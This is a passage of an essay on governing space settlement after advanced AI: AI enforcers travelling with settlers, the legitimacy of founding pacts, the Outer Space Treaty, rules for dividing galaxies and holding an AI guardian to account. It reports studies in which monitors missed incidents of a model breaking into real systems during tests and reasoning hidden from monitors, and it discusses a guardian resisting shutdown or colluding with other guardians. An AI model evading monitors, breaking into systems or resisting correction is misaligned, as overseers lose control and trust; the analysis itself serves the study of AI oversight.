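Keeping copies in many places would let the institution survive local disasters, and stored energy would carry it through years when volcanic dust blocked the Sun. Later it could spread to other stars. Finnveden and colleagues see alien civilisations as the main threat it might not survive, since these might be stronger, but expect any meeting to be billions of years away. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They are more confident about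 storage and defence than about keeping AIs loyal.

The argument about revolt and attack assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. An institution weak enough for its members to overrule could preserve its values just as accurately, but a coalition of them could destroy it. The paper therefore makes a stronger case for a lasting singleton than for a lasting intermediate institution.

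Its most useful suggestion for rivals is that two powers that distrust each other's future governments could jointly design an AI that embodies a compromise between them, and give it the means to enforce that compromise. They would no longer have to predict each other's politics for centuries, but each would have to be sure that the other had not secretly designed the AI to favour its own side.

### Sending an enforcer with the settlers

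An enforcer that travelled with an expedition would remove most of the delay. With the original numbers, a response within a year would deter even a civilisation that valued next year half as much as this year. The enforcer would also know more about local conditions than anyone at home.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that distance is no obstacle in principle, because each expedition can carry an exact copy of the same values. Enforcers in different systems might come to apply those values differently, but they could carry a fixed procedure for settling such differences if they met. This addresses changes in the stored agreement, but the enforcer would still have to keep its power over settlers who might want to remove it.

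A system sent with the settlers to enforce an agreement would have to grow with the settlement. If it starts with half of the expedition's machines, and the settlers' half doubles every year while its own stays the same, after ten years it would have less than 0.1% of the total. It could keep pace by building machines of its own. It could also control something every new factory needs, such as the software that runs it, but the settlers would then depend on the system completely. They would also have thousands of years to look for its weaknesses, and it would get no help from home.

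Whoever builds the enforcers would have to choose between identical and varied designs. Suppose there are 100 million settlements, and each enforcer has a one in a million chance of failing in a given century. If the failures are independent, about 100 settlements lose their enforcers every century, and their neighbours have to contain the damage. If the enforcers are identical and share one flaw, usually none fail, but in any given century there is a one in a million chance that they all fail together. Varied designs are safer against a catastrophe that spreads slowly enough for neighbours to stop, but not against vacuum decay, which a single failure could be enough to cause.

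Updates from home could correct a flaw in an enforcer, but whoever controlled the updates could take over every settlement. An enforcer that accepted no updates would avoid this risk but keep its flaws forever. The founders could require several independent civilisations to approve each change, though a vote between distant stars could take centuries.

A narrow task would make the enforcer easier to design and less dangerous. Finnveden and colleagues note that an AI meant to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction need not judge every borderline case exactly as its makers would, as long as it stops flagrant violations. An enforcer could similarly block the launch of invasion fleets, which are large and fairly easy to recognise. A ban on severe suffering is much harder to entrust to a machine, because the machine would have to decide which unfamiliar minds can suffer and search private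 computers to find them.

The scheme fails if anyone can leave without an AI enforcer aboard. Before each launch, the other parties would have to inspect the ship and confirm that its enforcer was the AI they had approved. They would also have to prevent secret launches from anywhere in the solar system. This requires a strong common authority at home at least until the first wave of settlement has left, even if none is needed afterwards.

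### Present limits of AI oversight and US–China agreement

Nobody can yet build an enforcer that deserves this much trust. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its Claude models to be low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that a recent Claude model can solve far more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, which gives monitors less to read. Monitors also miss things in the records they do have.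 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even over a period of months. A reliable enforcer may still be possible in the distant future, but these findings are a reason to doubt that one will be ready if settlement begins soon after transformative AI.

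Agreement between rival powers is also at an early stage. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not sign a treaty defining a breach or providing for inspections, so neither government could easily show that the other had broken the agreement. A treaty extending the principle to all weapons would rule out armed AI enforcers that act without human approval, but a distant settlement might need one.

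## Who may found the arrangement and divide the stars

Before settlers take an enforcer with them, somebody has to decide what it will enforce. Few people will make that decision, and nearly everyone it binds will come later.

### Power, law and the right to rule

Effective power is the ability to make others comply. An arrangement is legal if it follows the rules in force. It is legitimate if its makers have a right to impose it, so that others have a moral reason to respect it. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 was law in the United States, and federal marshals enforced it, but people who hid escaped slaves did nothing wrong. A government in exile may be both legal and legitimate but have no effective power.

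*On Owning Galaxies* mocks the idea that shares in an AI company will soon buy moons and galaxies, and doubts that today's property rights will survive superintelligence. If they don't, a title to a galaxy will secure only what its holder can defend or others choose to respect. Unless one power is strong enough to ignore everyone else, legitimacy will then have some practical value, because parties who think a division is fair have less reason to overturn it.

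### Binding people who never agreed

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a proposal dated to July (Axios, *First look*, 2026), recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, and its plan depends on decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. Suppose two such powers sign a founding pact, with terms invented for illustration. The pact bans conquest and torture everywhere, puts an AI guardian on every probe, and gives each power 40% of the reachable galaxies and the rest of the world 20%. The two powers claim that it binds states without advanced AI, people not yet born, AIs not yet built, and any aliens the settlers meet.

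Actual consent would settle the matter, but only two governments have given it, and one of them may never have asked its citizens. Other states could sign later, but if the alternative is getting no galaxies, signing would be weak evidence that they consented. John Locke argued that people tacitly accept a government by living in its territory. David Hume replied that a man carried aboard a ship asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Someone born in a sealed habitat would be in nearly the same position. New AIs could consent or refuse as soon as they existed, but their makers could train them to consent.

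Another approach is to judge the pact by what people would agree to. John Rawls proposed choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows who they will turn out to be. People behind the veil would readily accept the bans, since any of them might be the victim. They would be less willing to accept the division. If the two powers have a fifth of the world's people, each of their citizens gets 16 times as much as each outsider, and someone behind the veil has a four in five chance of being an outsider. They might still accept the pact if the alternative were war. But the two powers largely control the alternative, so they can make an unfair pact look acceptable by threatening a scramble.

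Hypothetical consent also has limited force. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would surely agree, but may not take the patient's savings on the grounds that she would have agreed to that too.

A fair procedure could give people a reason to accept a result they dislike. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) summarises Jürgen Habermas's view that legitimate law has to come from discussion among free and equal citizens. A convention with seats for every state, and trustees for future people and AIs, would come closer to this than a deal between two powers. But somebody would first have to allot the seats. One seat per state gives Tuvalu as much weight as India, and one vote per mind favours whoever copies themselves fastest. The founders could not use the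 convention's procedure to justify their choice of rule, because theychoice has to be made before the convention can meet.

Good results might justify binding even those who cannot take part. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Everyone has reason to avoid a war that could destroy them. David Estlund answers that knowing better does not give anyone the right to rule. A doctor may know what a patient should eat without having the right to enforce that diet. The value of peace also cannot justify these particular percentages, since many other divisions would keep the peace too.

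All of these grounds support the pact's bans better than its division of the galaxies. The bans mostly forbid what nobody had a right to do anyway. An alien civilisation could hardly object to a rule that protects it from invasion, but it would have no reason to recognise a human power's title to a galaxy where it already lived. The founders could more plausibly claim to hold the galaxies in trust until others can take part. Rost finds this fiduciary view of government the most favourable to rule by an AI, but it requires that the beneficiaries be able to end the trust, which they could not do under a guardian that answered only to the two powers.

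### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves unsettled

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (United Nations 2002) contains the one widely accepted rule on dividing space. Article I makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind" and leaves all states free to use it. Article II forbids states to appropriate any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by "any other means". The wording covers distant galaxies as well as the Moon.

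The treaty leaves at least two questions open. One is whether a miner who removes ore from an asteroid has used the asteroid, which the treaty allows, or appropriated part of it. Another is whether a company can own what a state cannot. Article VI makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires states to authorise and supervise them. This suggests that a state may not license a company to appropriate territory, but the article does not say so outright. According to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, the United States provided for private property rights in space in a 2015 law, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have also passed space-mining laws. The Moon Agreement of 1979 set stricter rules on resources, but the main space powers did not join it.

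The third gap matters most for very large projects. Under Article VIII, states keep jurisdiction over the objects they launch, and landing or building something on another world does not change who owns it. Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" for the interests of others. A country could therefore surround the Sun with its own solar collectors without claiming territory, then tell latecomers not to interfere. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, expect something similar on the Moon, where the first to arrive would tend to take the best sites and later nations would have to work around them.

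They also note that the treaty has no real means of enforcement and no way to settle disputes definitively. It now has 118 parties, but the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies drafted most of it and shut out developing and Indigenous nations. Any party can leave on a year's notice, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it. A leading power could therefore withdraw lawfully before making its claim, though some lawyers would argue that the ban on national claims has become customary law and would still bind it.

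### Who gets the first share

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill warns that the default rule may be "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to grab resources keeps them indefinitely. He thinks this rule could squander almost all the value of the future. It would also reward whoever gets a head start in the solar system.

| Rule | Main argument for it | Who starts ahead | How it could go wrong |
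|---|---|---|---|
| First come | Rewards those who take the risk, and needs no central office | Whoever launches first | A wasteful race |
| Equal shares per person | Nobody alive made the stars, so nobody has a better claim | Populous countries | People multiply their claims by copying themselves, or sell too cheaply |
| Auction | Resources go to those who will give up most for them | Whoever is rich on the day | Wealth from the AI boom buys the universe |
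| Common ownership | Keeps decisions open for later generations | Whoever controls the common body | The body becomes a singleton, or never decides anything |

In the classic defence of first come, first served, Locke argued that people acquire unowned land by working on it, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. A first settler could meet this condition by taking one star out of billions, but not by sending probes to take every galaxy. It is also unclear how much a probe acquires. Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has just lost the juice, and the same question applies to a one-kilogram probe that lands in a galaxy.

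With about 10 billion galaxies within reach and just over 8 billion people alive, equal shares would give each person slightly more than one galaxy. If one person were copied eight billion times and each copy received a share, everyone else's share would halve. Officials could treat all the copies as one claimant, but copies who had lived apart for a century would have a good case for being different people. Dividing everything equally among the living would also leave nothing for people born later.

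An equal division of space could become unequal if people can sell their shares. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* criticises a future in which people receive claims on space and can sell them freely. After the Soviet collapse, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had control. The essay argues that the stakes would be higher in space, because minds that run on computers could use more energy to live longer, and someone with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. It suggests banning the transfer of shares, including by long lease. A ban would protect people from bad deals, but it would also stop those who care only about Earth from trading their galaxies for guarantees at home, which is how a market was supposed to produce layered division.

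The essay's other suggestion is to allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and each further 1,000-light-year shell later. If resources were spread evenly, the second shell would hold seven times as much as the first and the third 19 times as much, so the first round would leave most resources unallocated. But whoever settles the first shell will be closest to the second, so somebody would have to hold them back until the next round.

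Dworkin imagined an auction in which shipwrecked people on an empty island each receive the same number of clamshells and bid for everything on it. The auction is repeated until nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own. If space were divided this way, people attached to Earth would spend their shells there, and others would get far more matter much further away. Giving everyone equal shells removes the advantage of existing wealth, but the organisers still have to decide who gets shells.

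The choice of rule also affects how people behave before the division. If they expect wealth or bargaining power when AGI arrives to fix everyone's share permanently, they have a reason to grab what they can and to resist safety measures that delay them. Settling the rule early may therefore help. 80,000 Hours suggests that states might agree more easily about the very distant future because they have little immediate interest in it, but acknowledges that this may not hold in practice. Once states can reach the galaxies, they may also be quick to abandon a promise that required no sacrifice when they made it.

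### How starting shares change the bargain

Suppose one power has 90% of the world's rockets and 10% of its people. It values all the distant galaxies together at 100 and the Milky Way at 1. Everyone else values the distant galaxies together at 100 and the Milky Way at 100. The two sides start with the shares the rule gives them, then trade until they reach the Nash bargaining solution.

| Starting rule | Power's starting share of everything | Power's score, before and after trade | Everyone else's score, before and after | Distant galaxies the power ends up with |
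|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come | 90% | 90.9, then 100 | 20, then 100 | All |
| Half to each side | 50% | 50.5, then 75.25 | 100, then 124.75 | 75% |
| Equal shares per person | 10% | 10.1, then 15.05 | 180, then 184.95 | 15% |

Both sides gain from trade in every row, but the power's final share of the distant galaxies ranges from 15% to 100%, so we cannot tell which row is fair from the gains alone. If everyone else valued the distant galaxies at only 1, each side would finish with 100 in all three cases, whatever the starting rule. The first division therefore matters most when people want the same things.

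The calculation assumes that each side keeps its legal share if talks fail. If the power could seize 90% regardless of the law, the first row would apply even under a treaty providing for equal shares.

### Staying open to correction

A mistake in the first division, or in the rules that protect it, could last as long as the arrangement does. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), also by MacAskill, therefore proposes aiming for viatopia, a halfway state from which society is likely to go on to a future close to the best possible. People could aim for this state without knowing what the best future is, just as a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still see that an education will help.

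MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which commits to a particular end state, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives little help when the problems conflict. His provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes material abundance, very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and ways for better arguments to win out over time. It also includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible and making these structures stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. The last two are in tension, because any procedure for correcting a bad rule can also remove a good one.

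Making commitments temporary is one way to keep options open. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill cites Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, and talks on permanent ones opened after five years. The promise of a second negotiation helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* adds that members' votes depended on how much they used the system, so a temporary arrangement can still give members unequal votes.

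An expiry date is riskier for a rule that protects the weak. Suppose a ban on conquest comes up for renewal every 20 years, with a 1% chance each time that renewal fails. The ban would have a 40% chance of disappearing within 1,000 years and a more than 99% chance within 10,000. If repeal needed two failed votes in a row, and the votes were independent, the risk over 10,000 years would fall to about 5%. In practice, the votes would not be independent, because a faction that won the first would use the next 20 years to win the second. The delay would also slow the repeal of a rule that turned out to be harmful.

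Temporary property in space could be hard to end, because somebody may have to evict the people born around a star when its lease expires. Agreements about satellites don't have this problem, since the parties can write a new one. Temporary rules would work better before settlement. MacAskill suggests restrictions that take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins or the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's, and a clause making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes building support for a reading of the Outer Space Treaty under which space grabs are clearly illegal.

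An arrangement could also make some rules harder to change than others. It might entrench the bans on conquest and torture and the right to leave, while letting later generations revise the rules on taxes and unclaimed territory. But even entrenched rules need interpretation. The *AI 2040* supplement on space suggests that working out the exact bounds of torture and slavery might take considerable reflection by superintelligent AI. A future court could keep the ban on torture but rule that digital minds feel no pain, which would leave them outside its protection. The founders could make it easy to add to the list of protected beings and hard to remove any, but a faction might then outlaw a rival's way of life by getting the rival's tools classed as protected beings.

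Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes giving every colony a "nightwatchman", an AI powerful enough to stop conquest, galaxy-wide catastrophe and astronomical suffering, and accepts that this would be a form of lock-in. If the AI's code is too hard to change, it may block moral progress, but if it is too easy to change, rogue actors will rewrite it. The nightwatchmen could take updates from legitimate authorities, for example after a universal vote, and might switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies out of each other's reach. Most lives might come after that point, so most people might live without surveillance, but also without a nightwatchman to stop cruelty.

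Critics can say that viatopia merely postpones the choice of values. Someone still has to decide who joins the deliberation and what counts as a better argument, and believers who think scripture has already settled which values are right will not regard centuries of open debate as neutral. Populations can also change during the delay. If some groups double in size every decade, they will dominate whatever body finally decides.

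This objection defeats any claim that viatopia is neutral, but not the case for waiting. Postponing a choice is worthwhile if later people will know more and nobody can use the delay to take the choice away from them. An interim order therefore needs limits on growth and territorial claims from the start, and those limits are substantive choices that somebody has to defend now.

### Holding an AI guardian to account

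If an AI guardian keeps the interim order, the people it governs need a way to control it. Rost considers the most favourable version, in which the AI at least tries to do its job, has authority only over a defined task such as checking that states keep a treaty, and needs regular reauthorisation from human institutions that can suspend or replace it. The paper applies six tests and compares each with an existing institution.

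| Test | What the governed need | Comparison | Result for the guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Reasons they can understand and judge | A sentencing algorithm in Wisconsin | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Information, explanations and penalties | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Power to correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress, though this is contested |
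| Non-domination | Control over anyone able to interfere at will | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Decisions at the lowest level that can handle them | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | A system that survives the guardian's breakdown | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

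Rost warns that classifying accountability outside the four structural failures may understate the problem. A central bank can be secretive and still answer to legislators, who can see whether inflation is on target and replace the bank's head. Those checks tend to fail together when an AI is far more capable than its overseers. Suppose the guardian destroys a ship and says the ship carried a device for triggering vacuum decay. Overseers who cannot follow the physics cannot judge the explanation, so they don't know whether to impose a penalty.

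The guardian might also be difficult to shut down. In 458 BC, Rome made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military crisis, and he resigned after sixteen days. But he lived among people who expected him to step down and could make him suffer for refusing. If a guardian could defeat everyone, either its goals would have to lead it to accept correction or its design would have to make resistance impossible, and nobody has shown how to guarantee either at that level of ability.

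The finding on non-domination relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, under which a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could interfere at will. By this standard, a benevolent AI guardian dominates everyone because it is so much more capable. The finding on subsidiarity concerns how a guardian's limited task could expand. Parliaments may hand over more and more tasks because the guardian does them better, a crisis may provide an excuse for it to exceed its powers, or the limits of its task may be vague from the start. For example, a guardian charged with preventing superweapons has a reason to inspect factories, then laboratories and eventually physics lessons. Rost thinks independent judges with the power to enforce the limits might help.

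The verdict on legitimacy is less secure than the others because it assumes that people could not follow the AI's reasoning even with full access to it. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Someone who could never factorise a huge number can check the factors by multiplying them. A guardian might be able to give people similarly checkable evidence that a ship is armed, though not that a new kind of mind is suffering. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by results. This suits blocking invasion fleets, which people can observe, better than preventing rare disasters, since a century without one may mean only that nobody tried to cause one.

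The tests also come from democratic and republican theory, so an AI that nobody can understand might seem bound to fail them. Rost replies that human institutions get mixed results. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but they could still be unfair to an AI. Even if they are fair, few human institutions would pass all six, and the paper does not compare a flawed guardian with the dangers of having none. It also considers only a single AI. Several guardians that checked one another would make the system more resilient, but people would then depend on the guardians not to collude. Forethought treats reliability as decisive, and would probably oppose its own nightwatchmen without strong guarantees that they would enforce only the narrow code.

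### A standard for strangers

Civilisations that have never met share no constitution, and light-speed delays could make it impractical to write one. The AI researcher Andrew Critch suggests in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* that they might still be able to predict some common standards. The idea comes from Thomas Schelling's work on coordination without communication. Two people who know they have to meet in Paris tomorrow but can't contact each other will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon.

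Critch applies this to moral questions by imagining that members of every plausible kind of civilisation are asked separately whether stealing is good or bad, when all of them know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. The "Schelling answer" is the one they would converge on. Critch defines stealing broadly, as violating another agent's resource boundaries without permission in a way that upsets stable expectations about who controls what. Any civilisation needs some of these expectations to plan, so the case for "bad" is short and easy to find, while the case for "good" needs contrived assumptions. Everyone can notice this difference and expect others to notice it, so they choose "bad".

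This is a prediction about what such beings would answer, all else being equal. It does not imply that stealing is wrong, and a civilisation that lives by plunder could recognise the standard and ignore it. Critch uses the same method to conclude that it is Schelling-bad to destroy another civilisation or to impose values on it under threat of force. That is close to non-interference and could give strangers a first guess about how to behave towards one another.

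One reader of the essay objected that the result depends on how the question is worded. A civilisation that robs only outsiders would split the question in two, and might expect agreement that stealing from one's own group is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Another reader doubted that very advanced agents would have much use for the concept of stealing. Critch replies to the first kind of objection that groups of civilisations have the same need for stable boundaries. This is convincing where civilisations trade or depend on one another, but much less so where they are thousands of light-years apart and hardly interact. Critch also gives more weight to civilisations that grow large, which could favour the standards of locusts if locusts came to fill most of the universe.

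Even a universal standard against theft would not settle how to divide the stars. It would require a civilisation to respect boundaries that others already recognise, and an empty galaxy has none. Critch thinks diverse civilisations would prefer bargaining and consent over unilateral seizure. That preference counts against "seizers keepers" when two parties know about each other and want the same galaxy, but it doesn't determine how large a share either should ask for.
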